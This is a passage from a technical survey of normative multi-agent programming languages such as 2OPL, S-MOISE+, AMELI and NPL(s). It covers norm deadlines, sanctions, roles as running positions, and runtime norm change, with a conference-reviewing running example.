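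The description of S-MOISE+ has the opposite fault, since it leaves out what the system blocks. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2005), in *S-Moise+*, explain the system using the example of a soccer team. A central program called OrgManager handles requests to join groups, adopt roles and commit to missions, which are sets of goals. It refuses a request that would give an agent two incompatible roles or exceed the maximum number of players in a role, so a team cannot have two goalkeepers. An agent can commit to a mission only if its role permits or obliges it to. In their 2009 slides, Hübner and colleagues say that OrgManager "regiments some norms".

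OrgManager does not enforce obligations, though it can list the missions an agent ought to take on. For example, a player called Lucio has the role of midfielder, which obliges him to commit to a certain mission once his team has started an attack. At first he doesn't, and Hübner and colleagues note that he is not following his obligations, but OrgManager does nothing about it. Their article leaves detecting such violations and sanctioning them to future work, which confirms Dastani and colleagues' main point. Later software from Hübner's group does detect non-compliance, but leaves the agents to decide on sanctions.

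Regimentation fails when agents can bypass it, as they can in S-MOISE+. Each agent normally sends its messages through a component called OrgBox, which lets it write only to agents with which its role has a communication link. Hübner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could avoid this restriction by using the underlying communication layer directly. AMELI prevents this by letting external agents communicate only through their governors.

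The two systems are therefore more alike than they appear in the 2008 comparison. Both block forbidden requests that pass through their own software, and both record obligations without responding when an agent neglects them. The 2008 language adds an automatic response to violations and a formal semantics that specifies exactly when that response occurs.

However, neither blocking nor automatic fines will make an agent act. Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu report in *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions* that AMELI cannot force an agent to do anything, even to move from one scene to another, so a scene can halt because a participant is missing or has stalled. Their examples include a patient's treatment under a medical protocol and the audit of an academic's file at a university. They propose a dispatcher, an extra agent that invites others to fill the empty roles and creates new agents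 if necessary, but an agent can still decline the invitation. AMELI also has time-outs, which move a scene to its next state if nobody sends a valid message in time. A time-out keeps the scene going but doesn't make the agent pay the bill. The obligation to pay has no time limit of its own in the 2004 system, so the unpaid bill never becomes a violation.

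## Obligations and prohibitions with deadlines

An unpaid bill becomes a violation only if the buyer had a deadline for paying it. The Utrecht group added norms with deadlines to its language in *Programming Normative Artifacts with Declarative Obligations and Prohibitions* (Tinnemeier, Dastani and colleagues, 2009). "Normative artifact" is another name for the organization. Each norm has a condition that brings it into force and a deadline that ends it.

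The group's example is a conference management system. Authors hand in papers in the submission phase, reviewers upload their reviews in the review phase, and chairs gather the reviews in the collection phase. Two of the rules are that papers must stay within a page limit and that reviewers must upload their reviews before the collection phase.

### Why a rule about single states cannot express "before"

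With the counts-as rules of 2008, a programmer might write the reviewer's duty like this, for reviewer R and paper P:

`{phase(collect), assigned(R,P), -review(R,P)} ⇒ {viol_late(R,P)}`

Suppose Ben received paper 547 in the review phase and has written nothing. Carla received the same paper after the collection phase began, because another reviewer had dropped out. It is now the collection phase, and both have the paper but neither has uploaded a review. Because these facts are the same for both, the rule classifies both as violators, although only Ben missed a deadline. No other counts-as rule over these facts can distinguish Ben from Carla, because such a rule depends only on the current state, and they differ only in when they received the paper.

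Uploading the review, however late, also removes Ben's violation, just as buying a ticket removed the passenger's. The rule derives nothing before the collection phase, so a reviewer's program cannot look up what it still has to do.

A programmer could add the missing memory by hand, for example by having the action that assigns a paper also add the fact `assigned_in_time(R,P)`. But every norm with a deadline would then need its own bookkeeping facts, spread across the effects of several actions. With the 2009 norms, this bookkeeping is part of the language.

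### Norm schemes and norm instances

Testerink, who built the first 2OPL interpreter to include these norms, writes them in the form

φₗ : ⟨φ_c, M(φₓ), φ_d⟩

where φₗ is a label, φ_c the condition, φₓ a state of the environment and φ_d the deadline. M is either O, for an obligation to bring the state about, or F, for a prohibition of it. The two conference rules could be:

```
review_due(R,P): <phase(review) and assigned(R,P), O(review(R,P)), phase(collect)>
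page_limit(P):   <phase(submission) and paper(P), F(over_limit(P)), phase(review)>
```

`over_limit(P)` holds if paper P exceeds a page limit, such as 15 pages. The deadlines are states rather than dates, so the review is due when the chairs open the collection phase.

These general rules are norm schemes, which don't bind any agent by themselves. When the chairs assign paper 547 to Ana during the review phase, the first condition becomes true with R = ana and P = 547. The organization then creates a norm instance, which obliges Ana to upload a review of paper 547 before the collection phase. Formally, an instance is a pair ⟨ns, θ⟩ of a scheme ns and a substitution θ, which gives each variable a value. In Testerink's definition, every variable in the state and the deadline must occur in the condition, so an instance always specifies who must do what.

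His organization has the configuration ⟨ι, Σ, Δ, δ, σ, ξ⟩, which consists of an identifier, the rules for the effects of actions, the norm schemes, the norm instances, the facts, and a queue of pending actions. The new component is δ, the set of norm instances. It contains an obligation for Ben when the collection phase begins, but it never contains one for Carla, because the condition `phase(review)` was already false when she received the paper.

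In 2OPL these norms replace the counts-as rules, while the effects and sanction rules are unchanged. If Ben misses his deadline, the organization adds the fact `viol(review_due(ben,547))`, which can trigger a sanction rule.

### The life of an instance

Testerink's distributed language from the same thesis spells out each step. Whenever the organization checks its norms, it first creates instances:

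δ′ = δ ∪ {⟨ns, θ⟩ | ns ∈ Δ and the facts entail the condition of ns under θ}

Then the organization removes every instance that it can settle. The first applicable row of the table gives the outcome.

| What holds at the check | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| The expiration condition | Lapses without consequence | Lapses without consequence |
| The state φₓ | Fulfilled | Violated |
| The deadline, but not φₓ | Violated | Obeyed |
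| None of these | Stays in force | Stays in force |

If an author registers paper 547 with 14 pages during the submission phase, the registration creates the page-limit prohibition for that paper. If the author then uploads a 17-page version, the second row applies and the author immediately violates the prohibition. If the paper is still within the limit when the review phase begins, the third row applies and the author has obeyed the prohibition. For Ana's obligation, the same rows have the opposite outcomes. She fulfils it as soon as her review is in the system and violates it only if the collection phase begins before then.

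Testerink added the expiration condition. If an author withdraws paper 547 while Ana is still reading it, an expiration condition `withdrawn(P)` ends her obligation, which counts as neither fulfilled nor violated. The three-part norm above has no such clause, and the organization checks its condition only when creating the instance. So even if the chairs take the paper off Ana's list, her obligation remains, and she violates it when the collection phase begins.

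The order of the second and third rows matters if the organization doesn't check after every change. Testerink allows checks at intervals, such as every ten updates, to save computing time. Ben can then upload his review after the collection phase has begun but before the next check. By that check, both the review and the deadline are present, so the second row applies and the late review counts as punctual. Conversely, an author who uploads a longer version just after the submission phase can violate a prohibition that should already have ended.

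An obligation requires a state to hold at some time before the deadline, and a prohibition forbids it for the whole period. Neither suits a requirement about one particular moment. In Testerink's main example, a driver who passes a road sign should have slowed to the indicated speed by the next one. He writes this as a prohibition on exceeding the limit, with the passing of the next sensor as its deadline. Suppose a car passes a sign for 80 at a speed of 108, and the next sensor is on the same segment of road. The organization has just recorded the 108, so the prohibited state already holds and the driver is fined at the first sign, with no chance to brake. The norm works as intended only at the end of a segment, where the next sensor belongs to an organization that has not yet recorded the car's speed. An obligation to be under the limit can be fulfilled too early, because a driver who passes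 the first sign slowly meets it at once and can then speed up before the next.

### Whether a fulfilled obligation comes back

After Ana uploads her review, the condition of `review_due` still holds, because it is still the review phase and she is still assigned to the paper. Under Testerink's rules, the organization then creates the obligation again, since it checks only whether the condition holds and keeps no record of instances it has removed. The review is already there, so the organization immediately settles the new instance as fulfilled.

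Testerink encountered this cycle in a related case. If a norm's condition and its expiration condition are both true, the organization creates and removes the norm instance forever. His interpreter avoids the infinite loop by stopping when a round changes only norm instances.

The return of the obligation affects Ana only if she deletes her review. The next check then creates an unfulfilled instance, and she has to upload a review again. So the norm in effect requires a review to be in the system when the phase ends, rather than one upload at any time before. A conference probably wants this, but it would be wrong for a one-time registration fee, because participants would have to pay again if the system deleted the fact that recorded their payment.

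The same mechanism determines how many times a missed obligation counts as a violation. Ben's instance is violated and removed when the collection phase begins. It isn't recreated, because `phase(review)` is now false, so he gets one sanction. If the condition were just `assigned(R,P)`, it would still hold in the collection phase. Every later check would then create an obligation whose deadline had already passed, producing another violation for Ben and also one for Carla. To be safe, an obligation's condition should stop holding by the time its deadline arrives.

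### The syntax and interpreter loop of 2013

Dybalova and colleagues use a version of 2OPL in which the norm also names its subject, meaning the agent it binds, and its sanction. The review norm becomes:

```
norm(review_due(R,P),
     (phase(review), assigned(R,P)),
     obligation(R, [review(R,P)], phase(collect), [late(R,P)])).
```

A norm consists of, in order, a label, a condition, and an obligation or prohibition. Obligations and prohibitions each have, in order, a subject, state, deadline and sanction. The condition, state and sanction can each be a conjunction of atomic facts, while the label, subject and deadline are single atoms.

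Naming the subject lets the organization notify the agent concerned, which may not be the agent whose action created the norm. In the game GeoSense, where players on foot pursue a virtual truck carrying radioactive waste, a coordinator can place a virtual coin on the map for one of the pursuers. That pursuer is then obliged to take a radiation reading at that spot within a set time, and the coordinator is forbidden to place a second coin there. A subject is always an individual, so the rule "some reviewer must read paper 547" cannot be translated directly. Dybalova and colleagues leave norms for groups to future work.

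The interpreter repeats the following loop:

1. Observe the agents' actions.
2. Update the facts with the effects of those actions.
3. Create an instance of each norm whose condition holds.
4. For each obligation in force, apply the sanction if the deadline has arrived and the state does not hold.
5. For each prohibition in force, apply the sanction if the prohibited state holds.

In the prototype that joins 2OPL to N-2APL agents, the agents themselves write the effects of their actions directly into a tuple space, a store that both the agents and the organization can read. The organization then responds to those effects, so it can punish an action but not block it.

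The combined system also restricts the norms so that agents can plan around them in reasonable time. Each deadline must be a set amount of time after the instance is created, and prohibitions never end, so neither conference norm could be used as written. The chairs would have to replace `phase(collect)` with something like 14 days, and if they later extended the review phase by a week, obligations already in force would keep their old deadlines. The page limit would apply to authors permanently, even if the conference allowed extra pages in the final version.

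A norm whose deadline depends on a clock can create repeated obligations. The GeoSense norm for readings includes the current time, `clock(Now)`, in its condition and sets the deadline at `Now + 15000`, which is 15 seconds later. The game's software writes a new clock value every second. While the coin is there, each new value satisfies the condition again and creates another obligation, with a deadline one second after the previous one. A pursuer who took the reading four and a half seconds late would have missed five deadlines and lost 1,500 points instead of 300. An interpreter that allowed only one instance per label would avoid this, but Dybalova and colleagues do not describe such a check.

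### Counting breaches, and duties that follow from a violation

The collection phase begins once, so Ben can miss his deadline only once. A prohibition stays in force for a period, so an author could breach it more than once, for example by uploading 17 pages, shortening the paper and then uploading 18. It makes sense to sanction a missed obligation once and every breach of a prohibition, and the 2013 loop does this. Its fifth step doesn't include removing a prohibition after a sanction, so a second breach can count.

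But the organization also counts a new violation at every check while a paper remains too long, as it does for the truck that stays in the forbidden area. Testerink's rules remove a prohibition after a violation but create it again while its condition holds, with the same result. Both designs therefore count failed checks. To count separate violations, the organization has to know whether the author has corrected the first one.

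It can learn this from a second norm. An obligation that arises because someone has violated another norm is called a contrary-to-duty obligation, and Testerink explains how to program one: the violation adds a fact, and that fact is the condition of the next norm. In the syntax of his distributed language, the page limit could look like this:

```
norm {
  name: page_limit(P).
  precondition: phase(submission), paper(P), not viol(P).
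  prohibition: over_limit(P).
  deadline: phase(review).
  violated: +viol(P).
}
norm {
  name: shorten(P).
  precondition: phase(submission), viol(P).
  obligation: not over_limit(P).
  deadline: phase(review).
  violated: +rejected(P).
  obeyed: -viol(P).
}
```

When the author uploads 17 pages, the organization adds `viol(547)`. This makes the first norm's condition false, so the prohibition doesn't come back, and the paper can remain over the page limit through any number of checks without another violation. The second norm obliges the author to shorten the paper before the review phase. If the author does, the organization deletes `viol(547)` and the prohibition returns. Otherwise, the paper is rejected when the review phase begins.

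The minus sign in `obeyed: -viol(P)` deletes a fact, so a consequence can restore an earlier state or take something away from the offender. Testerink likewise reads the sanction rules of the original 2OPL as removing a positive fact when the conclusion contains the matching negative one. This avoids the contradictions that arise if sanctions are only added to the facts.

Contrary-to-duty obligations cause paradoxes in deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, where the original duty and the duty to repair its breach must both be true at once. The organization avoids these paradoxes because it keeps a set of instances instead of reasoning about duties, and it removes the prohibition before it creates the obligation to shorten the paper. Testerink reports that the designers of 2OPL and similar languages gave up deontic logic because full deontic models are hard for programmers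 to build and few applications need them. As a result, the language does not detect conflicts. A programmer can oblige Ana to upload a review and, through another norm about conflicts of interest, forbid her to do so, in which case she will be sanctioned whatever she does.

### Leaving the punishment to an agent

In every version of 2OPL, the organization applies the sanction itself. The main alternative, NPL (Normative Programming Language), comes from the group that built S-MOISE+. Hübner, Boissier and Bordini designed it around obligations and regimentation. A translator turns the description of an organization, with its roles and missions, into norms in NOPL, a version of NPL.

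An NPL norm has the form `norm id: condition -> consequence`. One possible consequence is failure, which blocks the action that made the condition true. The other main one is an obligation with four parts, `obligation(a, m, g, d)`, which Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, explain as follows. Agent a must achieve g before the deadline d, as long as the maintenance condition m holds. The obligation starts as active. It becomes fulfilled if g comes first, unfulfilled if d comes first, and inactive if m becomes false. The review norm would be:

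`norm review_due: phase(review) & assigned(R,P) -> obligation(R, assigned(R,P), review(R,P), phase(collect)).`

The maintenance condition covers the case where a reviewer is unassigned from a paper partway through the review. If the chairs take paper 547 off Ana's list, `assigned(ana,547)` becomes false and her obligation becomes inactive.

However, an NPL norm cannot impose a fine, because its consequences do not include changes to the environment. If Ben misses his deadline, another norm can only oblige some agent, such as the chair, to reprimand him. Testerink points out that this design depends on an agent being able and willing to do so.

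The advantage of the 2OPL design is certainty. Ben's sanction follows in the same pass of the loop that detects the violation, so he cannot argue against it or hope that nobody will apply it. But unless the programmer foresaw his excuse, the organization records him as late even if he was in hospital, whereas a chair could listen to his explanation. Dybalova and colleagues concede that leaving the choice of sanction to agents is arguably more flexible.

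That flexibility makes enforcement less reliable. The chair may forget the reprimand, spare a friend or be offline, leaving the chair's own obligation unfulfilled. A further norm can oblige another agent to punish the chair, but that agent may fail too. Since a program has finitely many norms, this chain cannot continue forever. Either the last agent can neglect its duty without being punished, or the agents police one another in a circle and can all agree to do nothing, or a program applies the last sanction automatically.

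2OPL can combine the two approaches. A norm with the condition `late(R,P)` could oblige the chair to decide Ben's case within a week, with an automatic sanction if the chair doesn't. NPL needs something outside the language to carry out an automatic sanction. A 2OPL organization can carry it out itself because it controls the records that the sanction changes, such as a score or a list of rejected papers. If no program controls the sanction, as when a colleague refuses to work with Ben again, 2OPL has to rely on an agent, as NPL does.

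### Sanctions as a separate part of the language

Yan and colleagues extend NPL with rules for sanctions and call the result NPL(s). A norm can list sanction rules that are evaluated when its obligation ends as fulfilled, unfulfilled or inactive, so the language covers rewards as well as punishments. Each rule has its own condition and specifies the agent it targets.

In the paper's small example, one sanction can lead to another. An agent called alice has three seconds to achieve a goal. If she fails and is not in an emergency, a sanction rule produces the fact that she is to be fined 20. This fact and a second one, which supplies a multiplier of 10, activate another norm that gives an agent called bob two seconds to apply a fine of 200. If bob doesn't, a second sanction rule produces the fact that he is to be removed from the system.

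At that point Yan and colleagues assume that the environment can carry out the removal. The chain therefore ends in an automatic sanction, and bob's duty is only as credible as the software that enforces it. The interpreter only computes sanction facts, which have no effect until an agent, the environment or another norm responds to them. If the multiplier were missing from the facts, alice's fine would still be recorded, but nobody would be obliged to collect it.

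Yan and colleagues criticize N-2APL for tying each sanction tightly to its norm. The criticism also applies to the 2013 syntax of 2OPL, where the sanction is the last part of an obligation or prohibition, but not to the original 2OPL of 2008, where sanction rules were separate from the rules that detected violations and could respond to a combination of them. The conditions of those sanction rules could contain only institutional facts, so an emergency would have had to become an institutional fact before a rule could test for it. NPL(s) adds sanction rules that can test for circumstances such as an emergency directly.

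They also object that enforcement by a central authority becomes impractical in large distributed systems and usually limits the agents' autonomy by preventing violations outright. Neither objection applies to 2OPL as a whole. In Testerink's road network, each segment has its own organization, which applies fines automatically without preventing violations. Designers can decide whether enforcement is central separately from whether an agent or a program applies the sanction.

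The software for NPL(s) builds on JaCaMo, a platform that combines the agent language Jason, the environment framework CArtAgO and the organizational model MOISE. Its developers taught it at a leading AI conference in the tutorial *Multi-Agent Oriented Programming (with JaCaMo)* (Boissier, Bordini and colleagues, 2015). JaCaMo already used NPL for its organizations, and in 2024 Yan and colleagues also put an NPL(s) interpreter inside the individual agent. Each agent can have its own file of norms and sanction rules, and it keeps its record of past sanctions among its beliefs. The code is public in the MOISE project's repository.

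Yan and colleagues apply their system to myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt or milk. An agent for each valve estimates how fast the liquid flows, and a unit agent supervises the filling station. If bottles come out too full or too empty and the valve agent's record falls below a threshold, the unit agent makes the valve agent adjust its estimate. After three violations in a row, the sanction is to start the valve's self-cleaning procedure. After five in a row, the plant agent, which assigns orders, stops sending them to that station or calls for a human to repair it. The rules of 2008 had no memory, so they could not express sanctions that escalate with repeated violations, although cleaning a clogged valve is closer to maintenance than to punishment. Yan and colleagues had not yet tried the system on the real plant, and their design assumes that the agents responsible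 for carrying out sanctions always obey.

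## Roles and positions: how an agent acts inside the organization

The conference norms apply to reviewers, authors and chairs, but they don't determine who becomes a reviewer or what a reviewer can do in the system. So far, Ana has been a reviewer only because the facts include `assigned(ana,547)`. *Roles and Norms for Programming Agent Organizations* (Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer, 2009) makes roles part of the programming language. An agent that takes up a role receives a position, which is a program that runs inside the organization and has its own beliefs, goals and plans. The agent acts on the conference through this program.

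### Four requirements for a role

According to the paper, a role should be organization-centric, prescriptive, employable and declarative. An organization-centric role belongs to the organization and exists apart from the agents that play it. A prescriptive role specifies what its player ought to do. An employable role can be used by its player to get things done while the system is running. A declarative role describes goals and beliefs as well as procedures, so that an agent can reason about it.

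Earlier accounts of roles meet only some of these requirements. In computer security, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues define a role in *Role-Based Access Control Models* (1996) as a job function or title that connects a set of users to a set of permissions. Their roles are organization-centric, and they observe that a role is more stable than its membership because an organization's functions change less often than the people who carry them out. But the roles are not prescriptive. Sandhu and colleagues consider adding duties, which are tasks a user must perform, but leave them out of all four models because the idea needs more research.

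S-MOISE+ includes duties, as when the midfielder's role obliges Lucio to commit to a mission. However, the role only affects which of Lucio's requests the central program accepts, and doesn't run as a program itself.

An earlier model by Dastani and others gives each role beliefs and goals, which the agent playing the role should consider adopting. The model is declarative and prescriptive, but it works only if the agent has beliefs and goals and is willing to adopt new ones. An organization that treats agents as black boxes can't assume either.

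The 2009 design most closely resembles an extension of JADE, a widely used Java framework for agents. In *Adding Organizations and Roles as Primitives to the JADE Framework*, Baldoni, Boella and colleagues implement each role as a running Java program inside the organization. A shop, for example, contains a program for each buyer and each seller. The role gives the agent playing it "powers", which the agent invokes and the role executes. In one of their examples, a director's signature commits the whole company. The 2008 Utrecht language could not express such powers.

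These roles are organization-centric and employable, but they are written in ordinary Java. The player receives a list of powers and must know what each is for. To give a role explicit beliefs and goals, a programmer must add a separate rule engine.

### The life of a position

A position is a tuple of five parts:

⟨label, beliefs, goals, plans, active⟩

The label identifies the position, and the last part records whether the position is active. The other three also appear in 2APL, but here they belong to the organization. A role is a template from which the organization makes positions, so a conference with 40 reviewers has one reviewer role and 40 reviewer positions.

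An agent enters a role by enacting it. Each role has a constructor, which is code that builds the new position, and a guard, which is a condition that must hold before the constructor can run. In the paper's example, an agent called John asks to become a reviewer. He has an invitation and agrees to review three papers, and the organization gives him an inactive position. With invented names for the facts, the position might be:

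⟨reviewer(john), {max_papers(3)}, {}, Π, inactive⟩

Π stands for the plans in every reviewer's position, such as one for uploading a review. The goal base is empty because John hasn't asked for anything yet.

John must then activate the position before it can execute plans. The separation of enacting from activating comes from the earlier model by Dastani and others, in which an agent could hold several roles but have only one active at a time. Baldoni and colleagues keep the separation, but store whether a role is active on the player's side. The role has no access to this information, and its requests wait in a queue until the player returns. In the Utrecht design, the flag is part of the position, so the organization can check whether the position is active.

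John still has his duties while his position is inactive. The review norm doesn't mention the flag, so if he never activates his position, he misses the deadline like anyone else.

Once the position is active, John can delegate goals to it. For example, after writing his review of paper 547, he can give the position the goal of having that review in the system, and the position selects a plan to achieve it. He can also inspect the position's beliefs and remaining goals. This partly fixes a weakness of the 2008 transition rule, under which an agent receives no message when the organization refuses its action. If the upload fails, John can at least see that the position still has the goal.

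When John is finished, he de-enacts the role and the organization removes his position. In the JADE extension, when a player leaves, the organization destroys the role's program and deletes the player-role pair from its records. If a fine were recorded only in that program, the player could cancel it by leaving. Recording the fine among the brute facts, under the agent's own name, prevents this.

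The JADE extension also shows that an organization can learn little from an agent's promises at the start. The organization sends each candidate a list of the role's powers and the abilities it requires, and the candidate replies whether it can play the role. Baldoni and colleagues note that a candidate could lie. The organization discovers this only when the player fails to do something the role requests, and the player then loses the role. Similarly, the guard can check that John agreed to review three papers, but not that he will review them.

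### The only route to the shared state

In the 2009 language, only positions can change the brute facts. John's agent can upload a review only by asking its position, whose plan then performs the action. The plan belongs to the organization, which also stores the facts and applies the norms, so every change to the shared state passes through the organization's code.

Like positions, AMELI's governors stand between the agents and the system. They relay what an agent decides to send, whereas a position can itself work out how to achieve a goal.

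Role-based access control also places a role between a user and the data, and the comparison shows what a position adds. Sandhu and colleagues' basic model has sets of users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. One relation, UA ⊆ U × R, assigns users to roles, and another, PA ⊆ P × R, assigns permissions to roles. A user opens a session s and activates some of their roles, written roles(s). The permissions available in the session are then:

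⋃ {p | (p, r) ∈ PA}, taken over every r in roles(s)

Suppose Ana is both an author and a reviewer. The author role permits her to upload papers, and the reviewer role permits her to read other people's. If she activates both roles in one session, she has both permissions. If she activates only the reviewer role, she can read but not upload. Sandhu and colleagues leave this choice to the user, who can keep a powerful role switched off until it is needed. They focus on human users but say that the concept of a user can include autonomous agents.

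A permission specifies only whether a user may perform an operation. The role has no plans and never acts. As Sandhu and colleagues write, "Ultimately, it is a user who exercises permissions." Their model also leaves out control over sequences of operations, such as the steps a purchase requisition must go through before anyone can issue an order. A position can carry out such a sequence because it has plans to follow and beliefs that record its progress.

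The difference is smaller when permissions cover larger operations. An accounting system can let a clerk "credit" and "debit" an account without letting the clerk write to the underlying file. Each change then passes through code that the system's owner wrote, as it does with a position. Unlike a permission, a position has memory and goals, so it can keep working on a task after the agent has handed the task over.

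In access control, Sandhu and colleagues describe mutually exclusive roles, which one user may not hold together, so that issuing a check takes both an accounting clerk and an account manager. A conference could similarly use the guard of a constructor to keep the program chair from becoming an ordinary reviewer.

### Why the organization still needs norms

If the organization writes the program through which John acts, it might seem that it could simply write one that never breaks a rule. The page limit shows why a conference might not want to. In the 2009 paper, a violation of the limit leads to a fine of 250 euros. The author's position could instead count the pages and refuse to upload a paper that is too long, which would amount to regimentation. With the fine, an author who needs two more pages for a proof can have them and pay. In the notation of the 2008 language, the rules could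 be:

```
{over_limit} ⇒ {viol_pages}
{viol_pages} ⇒ {fined_250}
```

The position's plan for uploading a paper doesn't have to mention pages, because the organization applies these rules after the upload, with the same mechanism that fined the passenger on the platform.

Norms are also necessary because a position depends on its player. John's position can upload a review, but John has to write it, and no plan can make him do that before the collection phase. Baldoni and colleagues deliberately allow the same kind of failure. The programmer could make a role use a power directly, but in their system the role can instead remind the player that it ought to use the power, because the player may know more about when and how to act. If the player doesn't act on the reminder, the organization's programmer has to decide what happens. Sanctions for missed deadlines were still future work in their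 system.

Finally, some rules concern several positions at once. Suppose Ana and John write a paper together and submit it through John's author position. If the chairs assign the paper to Ana, her reviewer position can upload a review of her own work. Both positions have followed their programs, and the conflict of interest appears only when the facts about authorship and reviewing are combined. The organization's norms apply to both sets of facts.

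These reasons are not equally strong. More elaborate positions could prevent overlong papers and reviews by co-authors, although the programmer would have to repeat the same checks in several roles. But they could not produce John's review, because that requires the agent to contribute something. For such duties, the organization can only use a norm, however much of the agent's program it writes.

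### Labels or running programs

A much simpler design would use roles only as labels for assigning norms. The organization would record that John is a reviewer, the norms would apply to every reviewer, and John's agent would upload the review with its own code. Such a role is easy to program.

With positions, John's agent doesn't have to know how the conference stores reviews or in what order to fill in the form. If the procedure changes, the organization can rewrite one plan, and agents from many authors can keep delegating the same goal. The organization also controls the steps between a request and its effect, which a label can't make possible.

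In exchange, the agent loses its choice of means and can achieve only what the position has plans for. If John wants to send a correction after uploading his review and the programmer didn't include a plan for corrections, he cannot add his own. A position therefore removes some of the flexibility that enforcement was meant to preserve, even if no norm forbids what the agent wants to do.

Deciding who is at fault also becomes harder. Suppose John delegates his finished review a day early, but a mistake in the position's plan delays the upload until the collection phase has begun. The brute facts are the same as if he had been late, so the norm produces the same sanction. He may discover the problem by inspecting the position, but he cannot upload the review any other way. If roles were labels, the faulty code would have been his own. To be fair, an organization of the 2009 kind would need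 to record when a player delegated a goal, so that it could distinguish a late reviewer from a slow position.

Delegation can also reveal too much. If a bidder at an auction gives its position the goal of buying a painting for at most 900 euros, the auction house's program contains the bidder's limit. The bidder can avoid this by delegating one bid at a time, but then the position does little more than relay messages.

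In the later framework of Dybalova and colleagues, agents keep their own methods but write directly to the shared tuple space, so their changes no longer have to pass through the organization.

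## Changing the norms while the system runs

If far more papers arrive at the conference than the chairs expected, or several reviewers drop out, the chairs will want to change the norms. But those norms are part of a running program that already holds obligations for dozens of people. *Programming Norm Change* (Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer, 2010) extends the language with rules that change norms at runtime.

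The first of the two principles behind their design is that the system controls who may change norms and when. An agent that could edit norms freely could cancel its own obligations, so agents can at most bring about facts that trigger a change rule. For example, the chair's position could include an action that adds the fact `extension_granted`, while the reviewers' positions lack that action.

The second principle is to keep the code for changing norms separate from the code for enforcing them. If a programmer instead wrote every variant into the norms from the start, with one review norm for a normal workload and another for a heavy one, each norm's condition would become cluttered with special cases. Anyone revising the policy for changing norms would also have to edit the rules that determine violations.

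### Changing instances, schemes or both

A change can affect the general norm schemes, the instances that bind particular agents, or both, so the language has three kinds of change rule:

| What the rule changes | Norm schemes | Instances already in force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances only | Stay the same | Change | One reviewer gets an extra week |
| Schemes only | Change | Stay the same | A higher fee for new registrants |
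| Schemes and their instances | Change | Change | A later payment deadline for everyone |

The last two examples use the paper's conference fee, with invented amounts and dates. Suppose the fee is 300 euros, payable by 1 June. Ben has registered but not paid, so the organization holds an instance obliging him to pay 300 euros by that date. The chairs then raise the fee to 350 euros. Ben registered on the old terms, so his instance should stay as it is, and only people who register after the increase should owe the higher amount.

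Next, the payment site breaks down and the chairs move the deadline to 15 June. If this change affected only the scheme, Ben would violate his obligation on 1 June, while Carla, who registered after him, would have two more weeks. Here the rule must also revise the existing instances. Afterwards, Ben should owe 300 euros and Carla 350, both by 15 June.

As before, Δ is the set of schemes and δ the set of instances ⟨ns, θ⟩. When a rule replaces the scheme ns with ns′, the schemes become:

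Δ′ = (Δ \ {ns}) ∪ {ns′}

A non-retroactive change leaves δ as it is. Ben's obligation survives because his instance contains its own copy of the old scheme. A retroactive change also replaces every ⟨ns, θ⟩ in δ with ⟨ns′, θ⟩.

A non-retroactive rule does not by itself spare Ben the higher fee. Under the rule in Testerink's thesis, the organization creates an instance of a scheme whenever the scheme's condition holds. If the new scheme's condition is just `registered(X)`, it also holds for Ben, so at the next check he would owe 350 euros on top of his 300. To prevent this, the programmer has to add a condition that Ben does not meet, such as having registered after the change.

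Lawyers make similar distinctions. *Towards runtime support for norm change from a monitoring perspective*, a poster by Gómez-Sebastià, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, lists four operations: prospective promulgation, retroactive promulgation, abrogation and annulment. Prospective promulgation introduces a norm for the future only, while retroactive promulgation also applies it to the past. In legal usage, abrogation repeals a norm but leaves its earlier effects in place, whereas annulment cancels them too.

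Unlike annulment, revising instances can't undo the effects of a violation that has already been settled. If the chairs extend the deadline on 2 June, the organization has already settled Ben's obligation as violated, removed the instance and applied any sanction. There is no instance left to revise, so a separate rule would have to refund his fine.

### Two change rules with numbers

One of the paper's rules lowers the number of reviews required per paper when the average load exceeds 5 reviews per reviewer. With 40 papers, 20 reviewers and three reviews per paper, the average load is 40 × 3 / 20 = 6, so the requirement falls to two reviews per paper and the load to 4. With 24 reviewers, the load would be exactly 5 and the rule would not apply.

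A programmer who wants a second rule to return the requirement to three when more reviewers join has to choose its condition carefully. Suppose the rule restores the third review whenever the load is below 5. After the first change the load is 4, so the second rule applies and raises the load to 6, which triggers the first rule again. The requirement alternates between two and three although nothing else at the conference has changed. To avoid this, the second rule should test what the load would be with three reviews per paper.

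Another rule in the paper, on the page limit, replaces one prohibition with two once the conference has more than 10 papers and over 25% of them exceed the limit. If 4 of 12 papers are too long, the share is 33% and the rule applies. It doesn't apply if 3 of 12 are too long, because that is exactly 25%, or if 4 of 10 are, because there are too few papers. Without the minimum number of papers, a single overlong paper could change the norm if it arrived first.

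With two prohibitions, the conference can set different penalties depending on how far a paper exceeds the page limit. For instance, the chairs could charge a small fee for papers of 16 or 17 pages and reject anything longer. If the four overlong papers had 16, 16, 17 and 22 pages, three authors would pay the fee and one would have to shorten the paper or withdraw.

### What the language leaves to the programmer

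Tinnemeier and colleagues acknowledge several limits. One is that the organization applies change rules in no fixed order. Suppose one rule adds 50 euros to the fee, another reduces it by 10%, and both become applicable at once. The program then allows a fee of 300 euros to become either 315, if the increase comes first, or 320, if the reduction does.

The language still doesn't detect conflicting norms, and a non-retroactive change can create a conflict when an old obligation remains in force after the policy that produced it has ended. A programmer could avoid this with a retroactive rule, but would have to notice the problem first.

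The organization also does not record a history of violations. The page-limit rule can therefore count the papers that are too long now, but not those that have since been shortened. If half the authors break the limit at some point but correct their papers quickly, the share in violation at any one time may never reach 25%. To count every violation, the programmer would have to make each one add a permanent fact.

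Finally, a change is reversible only under certain conditions. Suppose a rule removes a set of norms R and adds a set A, and a second rule does the opposite. Applying both gives:

(((Δ \ R) ∪ A) \ A) ∪ R = (Δ \ A) ∪ R

Undoing the change restores the original Δ if Δ contained every norm in R and none in A. If a temporary rule adds a ban that already existed, undoing the change deletes the original ban. Even when the norms return to their earlier state, any fines imposed in the meantime remain.

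### Revising norms from observed behaviour

The 2010 rules work only if the programmer foresaw the circumstances and knew the right response. From 2018, Davide Dell'Anna worked with Dastani and Fabiano Dalpiaz at Utrecht on organizations that check whether their norms serve the system's objectives and revise them if not.

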